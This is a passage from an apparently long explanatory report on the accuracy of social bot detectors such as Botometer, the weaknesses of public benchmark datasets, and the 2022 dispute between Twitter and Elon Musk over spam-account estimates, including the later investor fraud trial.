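The two sides' disagreement about data sharing is partly about different data. Cresci and colleagues say it is false that researchers don't publish their training and evaluation data, and Botometer's training collections are public. But Gallwitz and Kreil's main complaint is about researchers who use Botometer and don't publish their lists of supposed bots. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser make the same complaint, and Cresci and colleagues also recommend that researchers publish the accounts they examined along with the detector's results.

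Cresci and colleagues also reject the claim that the whole field is useless. They note that platforms have removed malicious accounts that researchers identified, and that later removals matched some findings about financial bots. They also cite a 2014 warning from the US Securities and Exchange Commission about fraud on social media, which followed research on bots. These examples are good evidence that researchers have found real bots, but they don't make an unchecked Botometer count more accurate.

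The 991 bots that promoted a candidate for mayor of Rome fit even Gallwitz and Kreil's narrow definition, so their claim that they had yet to see one credible example of a malicious social bot is hard to accept. Human inspection can also miss such accounts, as crowdworkers did with most of the Rome bots. This is less of a worry for the doctors and academics in the vaccine sample whose identities Gallwitz and Kreil confirmed, but they were a minority of the 121 accounts.

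### Comparing scores instead of counting bots

Yang and colleagues advise comparing whole distributions of scores. This removes the need to choose a threshold but requires a suitable baseline, such as the scores of accounts that tweet about another topic.

*One Year of COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation on Twitter* took this approach with BotometerLite. The median daily average score was 0.22 for all vaccine tweets and 0.25 for those that linked to unreliable news sources. The paper described this statistically significant difference as a higher level of bot activity, but did not claim that a particular share of the accounts were bots.

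Rauchfleisch and Kaiser advise against this method too, because they found that collections with the same proportion of bots could have quite different distributions of scores. Suppose, for example, that bots score 0.8 on average and make up 5% of the accounts in each of two discussions. People average 0.2 in the first discussion and 0.3 in the second, perhaps because the second is in another language. The overall averages will be 0.23 and 0.325. A researcher who assumes that people average 0.2 everywhere will estimate that 21% of the accounts in the second discussion are bots, about four times the share in the first.

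A significance test can't rule this out, because the difference in scores is real and only its explanation is wrong. A well-chosen baseline helps, but people who share unreliable news may differ from other people in how often they tweet, how long they have been on Twitter and many other things that affect their scores.

### Checking a sample from the study itself

Both the Botometer team and its critics recommend that researchers inspect some of the accounts in their own study. Yang and colleagues suggest using this sample first to decide whether Botometer helps at all, and then to choose a threshold. For researchers who can't label accounts, they suggest repeating the analysis with several thresholds. This can show that a result depends on the threshold, but a result that holds at every threshold may still rest on false positives.

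The best threshold also depends on the purpose. Pew Research Center chose its threshold for overall accuracy because it wanted to estimate roughly how many links on Twitter came from bots. A researcher who planned to name individual accounts would need a higher threshold, to reduce the risk of labelling a person's account a bot.

Estimating recall takes many more labels than estimating precision. A researcher can estimate precision by inspecting 100 flagged accounts, which takes a day or so. To estimate recall, the researcher needs a random sample, and if 5% of accounts are bots, a sample of 200 will contain only about ten. If the detector catches nine of them, its true recall could be anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%. Finding about 100 bots would mean labelling 2,000 accounts, or 17 days' work at the pace of Gilani and colleagues' four students.

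Rauchfleisch and Kaiser go further and recommend inspecting every flagged account where possible and, in a mixed dataset, sampling each language or topic separately. They also want researchers to measure how much the detector and the human labels agree beyond chance, and to repeat the scoring over time. They think experienced researchers can identify bots by combining a classifier with close inspection, but that the uncertainty is too great for automatic labelling on a large scale.

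### When detectors disagree

Another possible check is to run several detectors, as Cresci and colleagues suggest. In *Bot, or not?*, Martini and colleagues (2021) compared three detection methods on the same five political discussions and found that the methods disagreed. Cresci and colleagues cite this work as a warning that a classification can depend on the detector.

Even two equally good detectors will often flag different accounts when bots are rare. If both have the error rates from the base-rate example and make their mistakes independently, each flags 1,400 of the 10,000 accounts, but only 500 are flagged by both, 405 bots and 95 people. Another 1,800 accounts are flagged by just one detector.

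Counting only the accounts that both detectors flag raises precision from 32% to 81% and lowers recall from 90% to 81%, provided the detectors' errors are unrelated. They may not be, because an account with one tweet gives every detector little information, and many classifiers are trained on the same public collections of labelled accounts. Two detectors can therefore mistake the same people for bots.

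## A 2023 test of the public datasets behind bot detectors

Researchers train most bot detectors on the same few public datasets, and usually measure a new detector's accuracy on them too. Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) examined these datasets in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* and found 58 papers that had used at least one of them.

The MIT team originally wanted to study how harmful information spreads and needed to remove bots from its data. According to Walsh, in *Study finds bot detection software isn’t as accurate as it seems*, the researchers trained an off-the-shelf classifier on a dataset from Indiana University's repository, and it immediately reached 99% accuracy. They assumed they had made a mistake, because bot detection was supposed to be difficult. A second dataset gave similar results.

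### One to four yes-or-no questions

Hays and colleagues trained very small decision trees on the datasets to find out how simple the data were. Each tree classifies an account using one to four yes-or-no questions. When trees of different sizes did about equally well, the researchers chose the smallest.

If a tree this small matches the best published model, a few differences are enough to separate the dataset's bots from its humans. Either bots are easy to recognise in general, or the dataset's creators happened to collect bots and humans that differ in some unusual way. Testing on other datasets can help tell which, because a real difference between bots and humans should appear there too.

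The last column shows the accuracy of giving every account the dataset's more common label.

| Dataset | Most questions per account | Small tree | Best published model | Same label for all |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| cresci-2017 (the 2017 spambot study) | 1 | 98% | 100% | 76% |
| cresci-2015 (fake followers) | 3 | 98% | 99% | 63% |
| yang-2013 (accounts linking to malicious sites) | 4 | 96% | 99% | 91% |
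| caverlee-2011 (honeypot accounts) | 2 | 91% | 99% | 54% |
| TwiBot-20 | 1 | 82% | 87% | 56% |
| Accounts that Botometer users reported | 3 | 80% | 81% | 73% |
| Gilani and colleagues' accounts | 3 | 77% | 86% | 57% |
| RTbust's Italian retweeters | 4 | 71% | 93% | 51% |

Accuracy overstates the trees' performance on two datasets that consist mostly of human accounts. The tree's F1 was 19 points below the best model's on yang-2013 and 15 points below on the accounts that Botometer users reported.

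The largest gap in accuracy was on the Italian retweeters, where the best model, RTbust, used the times of retweets and the trees had no access to them. The gap is probably about 16 points rather than the reported 22. RTbust's precision of 93% and recall of 81% imply an accuracy of about 87% when half the accounts are bots, so Hays and colleagues may have mistakenly reported its precision as its accuracy.

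### Where the shortcuts came from

For cresci-2017, the researchers gave the learning procedure one yes-or-no feature for every word in the tweets. The most useful feature was whether an account had ever tweeted the word "earthquake". Accounts that had were almost all human.

The 2017 study described its humans as random Twitter users who had answered a question. Hays and colleagues looked at several of them and found that each had tweeted "earthquake" and that an automated account had then replied to ask about the person's situation. Cresci and colleagues later confirmed that the humans came from a project by Avvenuti and colleagues that used tweets to gather information about natural disasters. A detector that learned to identify humans by their mentions of earthquakes would classify an automated earthquake-warning account as human and anyone who never mentioned earthquakes as a bot.

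Asking whether an account had liked more than 16 tweets in its lifetime, a question reported in Fast Company Middle East's *New research*, worked equally well on the same dataset. Liking few tweets may be a real property of those particular bots, which mostly tweeted and retweeted, but an operator could easily make bots like more.

For TwiBot-20, the best single question for telling bots from humans was whether Twitter had verified the account. The dataset's creators had started from well-known users, many of them verified, and had automatically labelled every verified account human. The published scores imply that about 60% of the humans in the test were verified and practically none of the bots were. Treating every unverified account as a bot therefore catches nearly every bot but also flags the other 40% of the humans. On Twitter as a whole, where few people were verified, this rule would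 have flagged almost everyone.

In the honeypot dataset, an account's creation date was important for identifying spammers. Hays and colleagues suggest that Twitter suspended active spammers quickly, so few spam accounts were much older than the honeypot project, which began in December 2009. But a rule that treats accounts created after November 2009 as suspicious would flag most people in a dataset collected ten years later.

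Hays and colleagues don't recommend these rules as detectors. They are concerned that a classifier with a thousand features, or a neural network, can learn the same shortcuts without its developers noticing. If a detector has learned to treat accounts that like many tweets as human, a study that uses it to remove bots will also remove people who rarely like tweets, and its results will describe only the more active users.

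### Testing on a different dataset

The researchers next trained a random forest on each dataset and tested it on every other one. They used only features that almost all the datasets contained: the numbers of followers, accounts followed, tweets and public lists that included the account. Most of the forests had a balanced accuracy of around 50% on the other datasets, no better than guessing. The results were similar when the researchers used all the features that each pair of datasets had in common.

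They then combined all the datasets except one, trained a forest on the combination and tested it on the one they had left out.

| Dataset left out | Accuracy on the others | Accuracy on the one left out | Balanced accuracy on the one left out |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TwiBot-20 | 80% | 52% | 55% |
| RTbust's Italian retweeters | 78% | 52% | 53% |
| Gilani and colleagues' accounts | 79% | 58% | 52% |
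| Stock-market accounts | 76% | 55% | 56% |
| caverlee-2011 | 71% | 56% | 57% |
| Accounts that Botometer users reported | 78% | 64% | 56% |
| yang-2013 | 84% | 32% | 62% |
| 2018 US midterm elections | 78% | 77% | 77% |
| cresci-2017 | 77% | 83% | 84% |
| cresci-2015 | 81% | 87% | 83% |

On TwiBot-20, the forest was less accurate than labelling every account a bot, which would have been right for 56% of accounts. Its scores imply that it found about a third of the bots and flagged nearly a quarter of the humans.

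The 32% for yang-2013 is even lower, but for a different reason. The forest identified almost all of that dataset's bots but also flagged about three quarters of the humans, who outnumber the bots ten to one.

The two cresci datasets are exceptions because they overlap. All 3,351 bots in cresci-2015 are purchased followers that also appear in cresci-2017. The forest tested on cresci-2015 had therefore been trained on every bot in that dataset, so the result is almost no evidence of how well it detects new bots. Some of the older spammers in cresci-2017 also came from yang-2013.

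The midterm accounts are harder to explain. Hays and colleagues suggest that one research group collected them and the two cresci datasets using similar methods. But Botometer's developers in Indiana collected the midterm accounts, and Cresci's team in Italy collected the cresci datasets. The 77% may therefore reflect real but limited generalisation.

### How a detector can do worse than guessing

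Some of the forests had a balanced accuracy well below 50% on an unfamiliar dataset. This can happen when a pattern in the training data is reversed in the test data. Suppose a detector learns to flag accounts that tweet more than 20 times a day:

| Invented dataset | Bots above the limit | Humans above the limit | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Training: spammers and ordinary users | 90% | 10% | 90% |
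| Test: fake followers and journalists | 5% | 65% | 20% |

Reversing all the detector's answers would raise its balanced accuracy on the second dataset to 80%. But a researcher without labels for the new accounts can't know that the answers need reversing.

Botometer's developers had already found this problem while designing BotometerLite. Yang and colleagues trained random forests on single datasets, tested them on others and published the AUC scores. No dataset produced a classifier that worked well on all the rest, and some scores were below 0.5, which is worse than chance.

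They suggest two possible causes for the contradictory patterns. Annotators may have used conflicting standards, as when one team labels CNN a bot and another labels it human. Or the patterns may conflict only because the classifier sees so little of each account. In the invented example, the number of replies an account sends might distinguish busy journalists from busy spammers.

Swapping the training and test datasets could also change the result. Classifiers trained on other data usually did well on a collection of self-declared bots and verified humans, but poorly on the Italian retweeters. Yang and colleagues found no clear correlation (0.18) between how easy a dataset was to classify and how useful it was for training, but with so few datasets they could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

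### Leaving out one botnet at a time

*LOBO* (Echeverría, De Cristofaro and colleagues, 2018), short for "leave one botnet out", had earlier tested detectors on whole networks of bots that were missing from the training data. Its dataset contained more than 1.5 million bots in about 20 groups, including the Star Wars and Bursty networks, purchased followers and the 2017 spambots.

To keep the largest groups from dominating, the researchers used at most 30,000 bots from each group in one experiment and exactly 500 in another. When the training data included every group, their best classifier was 98% accurate in the first experiment and 94% in the second. When they left a group out of training, the classifier detected on average only 55% of that group's bots in the first experiment and 58% in the second.

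Echeverría and colleagues call the 55% almost as bad as random, which is too harsh. Tossing a coin would catch half the bots but also flag half the humans. With all the groups in training, their best classifier flagged only 1.1% of the humans. If that rate stayed about the same, catching 55% of an unknown network would be quite useful. But the rate could be higher for ordinary Twitter users, because the researchers found their human accounts by starting from one real person and following links between accounts.

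Detection rates also varied widely around the average. In the second experiment, the classifier caught 98% of the Bursty bots without having trained on them, but only 0.7% of a group of 3,320 spambots. The paper describes this group as the Italian candidate's retweeters, but there were only 991 of those retweeters, so the 3,320 were almost certainly the bots that promoted the Talnts app.

Adding a few examples to the training data often solved the problem. The table shows the share of each group's bots that the classifier caught after training on different numbers of them.

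| Group | No examples | 8 examples | 32 examples | 256 examples |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Probable Talnts bots | 1% | 72% | 95% | 98% |
| Spammers advertising jobs | 4% | 85% | 97% | 100% |
| Spammers linking to scam sites | 2% | 11% | 49% | 82% |
| Star Wars bots | 59% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Honeypot bots | 80% | 80% | 81% | 84% |

At the earlier estimate of $1.21 an account, labelling 32 bots would cost about $39. But someone has to discover the network first, and researchers found the Star Wars bots only by accident. More examples also made little difference for the honeypot bots, probably because these were unrelated spammers, so learning to recognise a few didn't help much with the rest.

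### Would specialised classifiers solve the problem?

Botometer version 4 has a separate random forest for each kind of bot. Hays and colleagues questioned this design's assumption that datasets containing the same kind of bot resemble each other. They trained small decision trees to predict which dataset an account came from. On seven datasets of spammers, the trees reached 75% balanced accuracy, compared with about 14% for random guessing. A tree with a single question distinguished two datasets of fake followers with 94% balanced accuracy.

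Some of the differences were obvious. For instance, the bots that promoted a candidate for mayor of Rome tweeted in Italian, and most of the bots that promoted pornography had liked several tweets, while other spammers had not. A spam detector that had learned to treat likes as a sign of a human could therefore miss the pornography bots.

This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that specialised classifiers fail, because two groups of spammers can be easy to tell apart and still share features that distinguish both from people. Hays and colleagues did not test version 4's full design, which had caught more unfamiliar bots than version 3 but also flagged many humans.

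Yang and colleagues recommend training on more varied accounts and, for the most accurate results, labelling some accounts from the discussion under study. Hays and colleagues doubt that adding more datasets collected in the same simple ways would help much. Both can be right, because a few examples from a network missing from the training data can help a great deal, even if thousands more accounts from a network already in it may add nothing.

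### Replies to the study

Cresci and colleagues consider it unfair to compare a tiny decision tree trained on one dataset with a general-purpose detector. That would be a good objection to using the tree as a detector, but most of the comparisons were with models that other researchers had trained on the same dataset. Cresci and colleagues also object to using whether an account is verified as a feature on TwiBot-20, because the dataset's creators had used it to choose the labels. Hays and colleagues were pointing out exactly this weakness, and BotometerLite also uses verification as a feature.

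Cresci and colleagues argue more convincingly that every bot dataset will be biased in some way, because one operator usually creates all the accounts in a network for the same purpose, so they resemble each other. But this can't explain the "earthquake" and verification shortcuts, which came from how researchers chose and labelled the human accounts.

They also accuse Hays and colleagues of making old criticisms look new by leaving out earlier work. The accusation is exaggerated, because Hays and colleagues' paper cites the LOBO study and four of the five works they list as missing. Researchers already knew that detectors generalised poorly, but the paper's newer contribution was to trace much of the problem to particular decisions about collecting and labelling accounts.

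Christopher Bouzy, who founded the detection tool Bot Sentinel, told Fast Company Middle East that the study left out methods other than machine learning, such as fixed rules, network analysis and behavioural analysis. Cresci and colleagues point out that it tested only supervised classifiers, not methods that compare groups of accounts. The transfer results don't apply directly to these other methods. But researchers need labelled accounts to test any method, and they often use the same datasets. For example, they tested Digital DNA against the humans who had tweeted about earthquakes. Digital DNA ignores the words in tweets, so it could not have told these people from bots by their wording, but they may still have differed from other users in how often they replied or retweeted.

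Schutzman, who co-wrote the study, puts much of the blame on Twitter, which never gave researchers a large set of reliable labels. Without one, they kept reusing whatever data earlier projects had collected.

### The same datasets in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still rely on these datasets. *BotUmc* (2025) reports results for a new detector on cresci-2015, TwiBot-20 and TwiBot-22. *Identifying social bots via heterogeneous motifs based on Naïve Bayes model* (2025) uses cross-validation on all three and a fourth, MGTAB. Cross-validation can't reveal whether a detector relies on a shortcut, because the shortcut works on the test accounts too.

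*A Comparative Analysis of Transformer Models in Social Bot Detection* (2025) uses TwiBot-22 and repeats the claim that the dataset's labels are 10.5% more accurate than TwiBot-20's. That figure apparently comes from the unfair comparison with the workers' 80% pass mark.

*Account-history features for social bot detection* (Katyal, 2026) trained a random forest on 2,432 accounts from another old public collection. Using only profile data, such as account age and follower counts, the model reached an AUC of 0.977 in cross-validation. But 46% of the humans were verified, compared with 1% of the bots, and the humans typically had many more followers, so the model may partly have learned to distinguish prominent people from obscure accounts. The only check on outside data used 100 TwiBot-20 accounts without labels, so it could not measure accuracy.

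Newer tests of generalisation give mixed results. *Boosting Bot Detection via Heterophily-Aware Representation Learning and Prototype-Guided Cluster Discovery* (2025) divides the MGTAB dataset into ten communities of connected accounts. Supervised graph detectors trained on one community generalised poorly to the others, even within the same dataset. Detectors that first learned general patterns without labels did better.

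In *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning*, Qiao, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the shortcuts during training. They used a language model to summarise each account's posts, then trained a smaller model on the summaries and profiles. They also used a second program to predict which dataset each account came from, and penalised the detector during training for retaining information that made this prediction easy.

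They trained on 13 datasets and tested on two others, TwiBot-20 and fox8, a 2023 collection that includes bots run by language models. Macro-F1 in the table is the average of the F1 scores for bots and for humans.

| Detector | Macro-F1 on TwiBot-20 | Macro-F1 on fox8 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random forest using profiles | 60% | 23% |
| Same language model, ordinary training | 73% | 70% |
| Qiao and colleagues' full method | 77% | 94% |

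The random forest scored 23%, again worse than guessing by coin toss, which would score at least 33% whatever the mix of bots and humans. The full method scored 94%, which is impressive for a dataset it had not trained on.

On TwiBot-20, the method was 80% accurate, slightly below the 82% that Hays and colleagues got by checking only whether an account was verified. The method's training data also included two collections made up entirely of celebrities or verified users, all labelled human. If the profile data it used included verification status, it could have learned from those collections to treat verified accounts as human, which would also have worked on TwiBot-20.

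## Twitter's own estimate and the 2022 dispute with Elon Musk

Outside researchers had to judge accounts from public data, but Twitter's staff also had private data. Every quarter, they used it to estimate what share of the platform's users were spam accounts. Year after year, the company told investors that the share was below 5%.

The figure became the subject of a legal dispute in 2022. Elon Musk agreed on 25 April to buy Twitter for $44 billion, then tried to withdraw on 8 July, partly because he believed that spam accounts were far more common than Twitter estimated. Twitter sued him in Delaware to make him complete the purchase. The court papers explain Twitter's method in more detail than its annual reports do.

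### How Twitter reached "fewer than 5%"

The estimate covered only "monetizable daily active users", or mDAU. Twitter counted an account on a given day if it logged in or was otherwise authenticated through the website, an app that could show advertisements or a paid product. Twitter averaged these daily counts over each quarter and reported 217 million for the last quarter of 2021, so 5% would be 10.85 million accounts.

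In a letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, Twitter (2022) described a manual review. Together with the court papers, the letter shows that it worked like this:

1. Twitter's detection systems and staff first removed the spam accounts they could find, typically more than a million a day.
2. Twitter picked accounts at random from those it still counted as mDAU, about 100 a day.
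3. Several trained reviewers independently judged each account. They looked at its profile and activity, and at private data such as its contact information and how its owner had registered it.
4. They labelled an account "false or spam" if it broke at least one of Twitter's rules on spam and platform manipulation.
5. Twitter averaged the results from the quarter's monthly samples.

In its reply to Musk's claims, Twitter (2022) said it reviewed approximately 9,000 accounts a quarter. Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick used the same number for the last quarter of 2021 in *Twitter, Inc. v. Elon R. Musk et al* (2022).

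Parag Agrawal, Twitter's chief executive, outlined the company's process for estimating spam accounts in a series of tweets on 16 May 2022, to which Musk replied with a poop emoji. Agrawal repeated the company's argument that a real person's account can look like a bot to outsiders, and said that private data often showed that a person owned it. He also said that outsiders could not reproduce the estimate, because they could not tell which accounts Twitter had counted as monetizable daily active users (mDAU).

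### Why 9,000 accounts can be enough

Musk (2022), in *Defendants’ Verified Counterclaims, Answer, and Affirmative Defenses to Plaintiff’s Verified Complaint*, objected that 100 accounts were less than 0.00005% of daily users. The percentage is right, but the precision of a random sample depends mainly on its size, as with Gallwitz and Kreil's 109 accounts:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

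Here *p* is the share of spam accounts and *n* is the sample size. With *p* = 0.05 and *n* = 9,000, the standard error is 0.0023, or 0.23 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the 95% margin of error, about 0.45 points. If reviewers correctly identified 450 spam accounts among 9,000, the true share would probably be between 4.55% and 5.45%.

| Accounts in the sample | Margin of error around 5% |
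|---:|---:|
| 100 (one day) | 4.3 points |
| 1,000 | 1.4 points |
| 9,000 (one quarter) | 0.45 points |
| 90,000 | 0.14 points |

A quarter's sample of 9,000 accounts is precise enough for most purposes, though a single day's would be nearly useless. At the pace of TwiBot-20's crowdworkers, labelling the quarterly sample would take 23 days, while labelling all 217 million accounts would take about 1,500 years. Human reviewers can therefore estimate how common spam accounts are on a very large platform, even though they can't find every one.

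Twitter needed a result of about 4.5% or less to be confident that the share was below 5%. Agrawal wrote that the last four quarterly estimates had all been well under 5%. Twitter gave Musk the exact figures but did not publish them, so outsiders could not check how much room for error there was.

### What a larger sample would not fix

The margin of error assumes that the reviewers label every account correctly. If they miss half of the spam accounts and never mislabel a genuine one, a result of 5% means that the true share is 10%. The formula used earlier to correct Botometer counts also works for human reviewers:

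| Spam accounts recognised | Genuine accounts called spam | True share if reviewers report 5% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 0% | 5% |
| 90% | 2% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 2% | 6.3% |
| 50% | 0% | 10% |
| 25% | 0% | 20% |

Reviewing nine million accounts would cut the margin of error to about 0.014 points, but it would not change any number in this table.

Musk claimed in May 2022 that at least 20% of users were fake or spam accounts. If that were true, reviewers would have had to miss at least three quarters of those accounts to arrive at 5%. Crowdworkers did about as badly in the 2017 spambot test, missing 76% of the newer bots, though they had neither Twitter's private data nor its reviewers' training. Having several people review each account doesn't help if a spam account fools all of them.

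Musk complained that Twitter's six-page explanation did not cover how the company chose its reviewers or tested the process. Twitter answered that it had explained its criteria and given him the reviewers' decision on every sampled account for a particular period. Neither the criteria nor the decisions show how many spam accounts the reviewers missed.

He also suggested sending the sampled accounts a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. This would have been a useful extra check for automation, but a person who sends spam by hand can solve a CAPTCHA, and a genuine user might ignore it.

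Musk also objected that Twitter had suspended more than 14 million accounts in the first quarter of 2022 after counting them as mDAU in that quarter. Twitter replied that these accounts had added less than 1 million to its quarterly average of 229 million. Both numbers can be right, because an account that is active for one day of a 90-day quarter adds only 1/90 to the average. If 14 million accounts were active for six days each, they would add about 930,000. Twitter also suspends accounts for reasons other than spam.

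However, Twitter did not always catch these accounts quickly. According to Musk's filing, 4.7 million of the accounts that Twitter suspended in the last quarter of 2021 had counted as mDAU in the previous quarter. The reviewers' random sample could have included such accounts before Twitter suspended them, so the 5% estimate did not automatically exclude them. But the estimate would have been too low if the reviewers judged many of them to be genuine.

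### Where the estimate of 9% to 15% came from

The best-known outside estimate comes from *Online Human-Bot Interactions*, a 2017 study by Varol and colleagues. The researchers used an early version of Botometer to score every account in a very large collection, rather than having people review a sample.

The researchers collected about 10% of public tweets for three months from October 2015. They kept English-language accounts that had sent at least 200 tweets in total and at least 90 during those three months, which left about 14 million. To turn the scores into a count, they tried different thresholds on accounts that already had labels and chose the one that classified the most accounts correctly. They then counted how many of the 14 million scored above it.

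The estimated share of bots depended on which labelled accounts the classifier was trained on. Training on the older honeypot accounts gave 9%, training on newer, hand-labelled accounts gave up to 15%, and mixtures of the two gave results in between. Changing the training data therefore moved the estimate by up to six percentage points, whereas random sampling error with 14 million accounts would be only about 0.02 points.

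The hand labels were also uncertain. *Online Human-Bot Interactions* reports that pairs of annotators agreed on 75% of the accounts they both judged, and that their agreement beyond chance was 0.41 out of 1. The honeypot-trained classifier matched the annotators' labels for an estimated 86% of the active accounts. The 14% mismatch is about as large as the share of bots the researchers were trying to measure, so their estimate of that share is accurate only if the missed bots and the wrongly flagged humans roughly cancel out. The estimate also partly reflects the share of bots in the labelled data, as other threshold counts do.

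Varol and colleagues thought even their estimate of 15% might be too low, because very sophisticated bots could have fooled the annotators. False positives could just as easily have made it too high.

### Two percentages of different things

Twitter's 5% and the researchers' 9% to 15% don't contradict each other. Twitter looked for accounts that broke its spam rules among people and organisations it could show advertisements to, while Varol and colleagues looked for automation among accounts that tweeted regularly. Four invented accounts show how much this matters:

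| Account | Twitter's estimate | 2017 study |
|---|---|---|
| Program that posts hourly storm warnings through the API | Probably not in mDAU, and allowed by the rules | Bot |
| Person who sends the same advertisement to hundreds of strangers by hand | Spam | Human |
| Person who reads tweets every day but never posts | Genuine | Not included |
| Fake follower that logs in through the app but never tweets | False or spam | Not included |

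The entries assume that both methods classify the accounts correctly. Twitter told the Delaware court that it permitted bots that report earthquakes or the weather, and that these were often helpful. It also denied that its SEC filings gave any figure for the number of spam accounts on the whole platform.

The higher percentage represents fewer accounts. In the 2017 study, 15% of 14 million accounts is 2.1 million, while 5% of Twitter's 217 million daily users is about 10.9 million.

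People often applied the 15% to the wrong group. In written questions that Twitter (2018) answered for the US Senate, Senator Mark Warner cited outside researchers as suggesting that 15% of accounts, or 48 million, were bots. The 48 million is 15% of 320 million, roughly the number of people who then used Twitter each month. But the study examined only 14 million accounts, chosen because they tweeted often in English, and it provided no evidence about the rest.

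Varol later argued similarly, in his comment on the Musk dispute, that any estimate depends on what behaviour counts as bot-like, how researchers detect it and which accounts they examine. He also called on platforms to be more transparent. Nieman Lab's *How many bots are on Twitter?* (2022) adds that many accounts mix the behaviour of bots and people, which makes a single percentage even harder to interpret.

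### Musk's counter-estimates

According to Courthouse News, Musk made his claim of "at least 20%" at a conference on 16 May 2022. AM 920 The Answer's *Elon Musk defends tweets in lawsuit* reports that he repeated it in court four years later, comparing it to "saying the grass is green". He attributed the figure to some analysts.

Two firms Musk hired produced lower estimates. Twitter's lawyers, quoted by Business Insider from a September hearing, said Cyabra estimated 11% and CounterAction 5.3%. Musk received both estimates the day before he sent the letter ending the deal. The letter described the share of bots as "wildly higher" than 5%, which CounterAction's estimate hardly supports.

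Cyabra used machine learning to judge whether accounts were authentic. Its chief executive told reporters that the report's confidence level was at most about 80%, according to KVIA. He also said the software would probably flag his own grandmother, because she jumps between topics, posts at unusual hours and makes many grammatical mistakes.

CounterAction soon produced a higher estimate. Its 18 July analysis put spam at between 10% and 14.2% of monetizable accounts, according to SecurityWeek. The firm worked with Emilio Ferrara, who co-wrote the 2017 study and had been hired by Musk's legal team. In his counterclaims, Musk put false or spam accounts at 10% or more of all mDAU and about 14% of the mDAU that saw any advertisements. These figures are similar to CounterAction's and may well come from the same analysis.

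According to the counterclaims, Musk's experts based the 10% on data they collected in the first week of July from the Firehose, Twitter's feed of public tweets and likes. They ran the accounts through Botometer and concluded that a third might be false or spam. Only about 30% of mDAU tweeted, retweeted or liked anything publicly, so the experts multiplied a third by 30%. They called the result a minimum because it assumed that the other 70% were all genuine.

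The estimate is a minimum only if a third of the visible accounts really are bots. If Botometer catches 90% of the bots among these accounts but also flags 25% of the humans, and it flags a third of the accounts overall, the true share of bots is (33.3 − 25) / (90 − 25), or about 13%. Multiplying by 30% gives less than 4% of mDAU, which is below Twitter's limit. An error rate of 25% is high but possible, since Botometer flagged 36% of a German news agency's staff in Gallwitz and Kreil's 2019 test.

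Twitter's lawyers also pointed out that the Firehose included many accounts that were not in mDAU, that Musk had not disclosed which Botometer score he treated as meaning "spam", and that Botometer had given Musk's own account 4 out of 5 earlier that year. The last point was effective in public, but one wrong score is weak evidence of the overall error rate. The objections about the population and the threshold are much stronger. Kai-Cheng Yang, one of Botometer's developers, also questioned the method, and said that Musk's team had not contacted him before using the tool (BBC's *Doubts cast over Elon Musk's Twitter bot claims*).

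### Reasons to undercount

Musk argued that Twitter's executives had a financial reason to overstate mDAU. In 2020, the company missed its financial targets and paid 32% of the planned amount into its executives' cash bonus pool. In 2021, it added an mDAU goal to the bonus formula and paid the full amount. Twitter called the argument irrelevant to the merger agreement and said it had adopted mDAU openly in 2019.

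In a whistleblower complaint that became public in August 2022, Peiter Zatko, whom Twitter had dismissed as head of security that January, alleged that executives could earn bonuses of up to $10 million for increasing daily users but had no such reward for reducing spam. He also wrote that they had little reason to measure bots among the millions of active accounts outside mDAU. Agrawal called his account a false narrative.

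These incentives are a good reason to want an independent check, but they don't prove that Twitter's reviewers miscounted. Twitter did find one error that had inflated mDAU. From March 2019, when a person used one of several linked accounts, Twitter counted all of them as active. Three days after Musk signed the agreement, Twitter disclosed the error and put its effect at less than 1% of mDAU.

### What the courts tested

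McCormick called the data requests from Musk's lawyers "absurdly broad" because, taken literally, they covered trillions of data points about some 200 million accounts. On 25 August 2022, she instead ordered Twitter to hand over the 9,000 accounts from its review of the last quarter of 2021, with documents showing how it had selected them.

This was the best opportunity anyone outside Twitter had to test the estimate. In a later letter, the Delaware Court of Chancery noted that Twitter had supplied another 900 gigabytes of data, including 15 million combinations of user and IP address for the sampled accounts. Musk's lawyers also wanted records of past suspensions, which would have let them count the accounts that reviewers had judged genuine but Twitter had later suspended for spam.

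Twitter hired Justin McCrary, a law professor at Columbia, as an expert on the sampling, according to Cornerstone Research's *In re Twitter Inc v Elon Musk et al*. On 5 October, less than two weeks before the trial was due to start, Musk agreed to pay the original price, and the sale closed on 27 October without a trial. The court therefore never decided whether the reviewers' labels were accurate, whether Musk's estimates were better or whether the bonuses had influenced the count.

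Investors who had sold Twitter shares sued Musk over his May 2022 statements about the deal, and the case later went to trial. On 13 May, he had tweeted that the purchase was "on hold" while he awaited details supporting the 5% figure. On 17 May, he tweeted that it could not go ahead until Agrawal proved the figure, as reported in Claims Journal's *Elon Musk’s Bid to Set Aside Twitter Fraud Verdict Rejected* (2026).

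At the trial in March 2026, Agrawal and Ned Segal, Twitter's former finance chief, disputed Musk's claim that they had lied to him about spam. They testified that bots had been one of nearly 20 topics at their first meeting with him after the agreement. A second meeting a week later focused on bots, but Musk chose not to attend, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s Spam Frustration Was ‘Confusing’ to Ex-Twitter Executives* (2026).

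The jury found that both tweets had misled investors. It cleared Musk of a deliberate scheme to lower the share price and treated his podcast remark as opinion (Michigan Public, 2026). In July, the judge upheld the verdict on the first tweet but not the second, because the second had not moved the share price (Reuters, *US judge rejects Elon Musk’s bid to set aside Twitter fraud verdict*, 2026).

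The verdict on the 13 May tweet does not mean that Twitter's 5% estimate was correct. The judge found substantial evidence that the tweet was untrue because Musk had never put the deal on hold (The Next Web's *Judge upholds the verdict that Musk defrauded Twitter investors* (2026)). On 23 November 2026, Musk asked an appeals court to reverse the verdict, arguing that the investors had not shown that his tweet caused Twitter's share price to fall (The News International's *Elon Musk takes Twitter fraud verdict fight to US appeals court* (2026)).

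## Accounts run by language models, from the fox8 network to X in 2026

A month after Musk took over Twitter, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to write fluent prose on request). Until then, bot operators had mostly relied on templates, copied tweets and lists of quotations. Now they could generate different text for every account, including sensible replies to strangers.

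### How refusal messages exposed fox8

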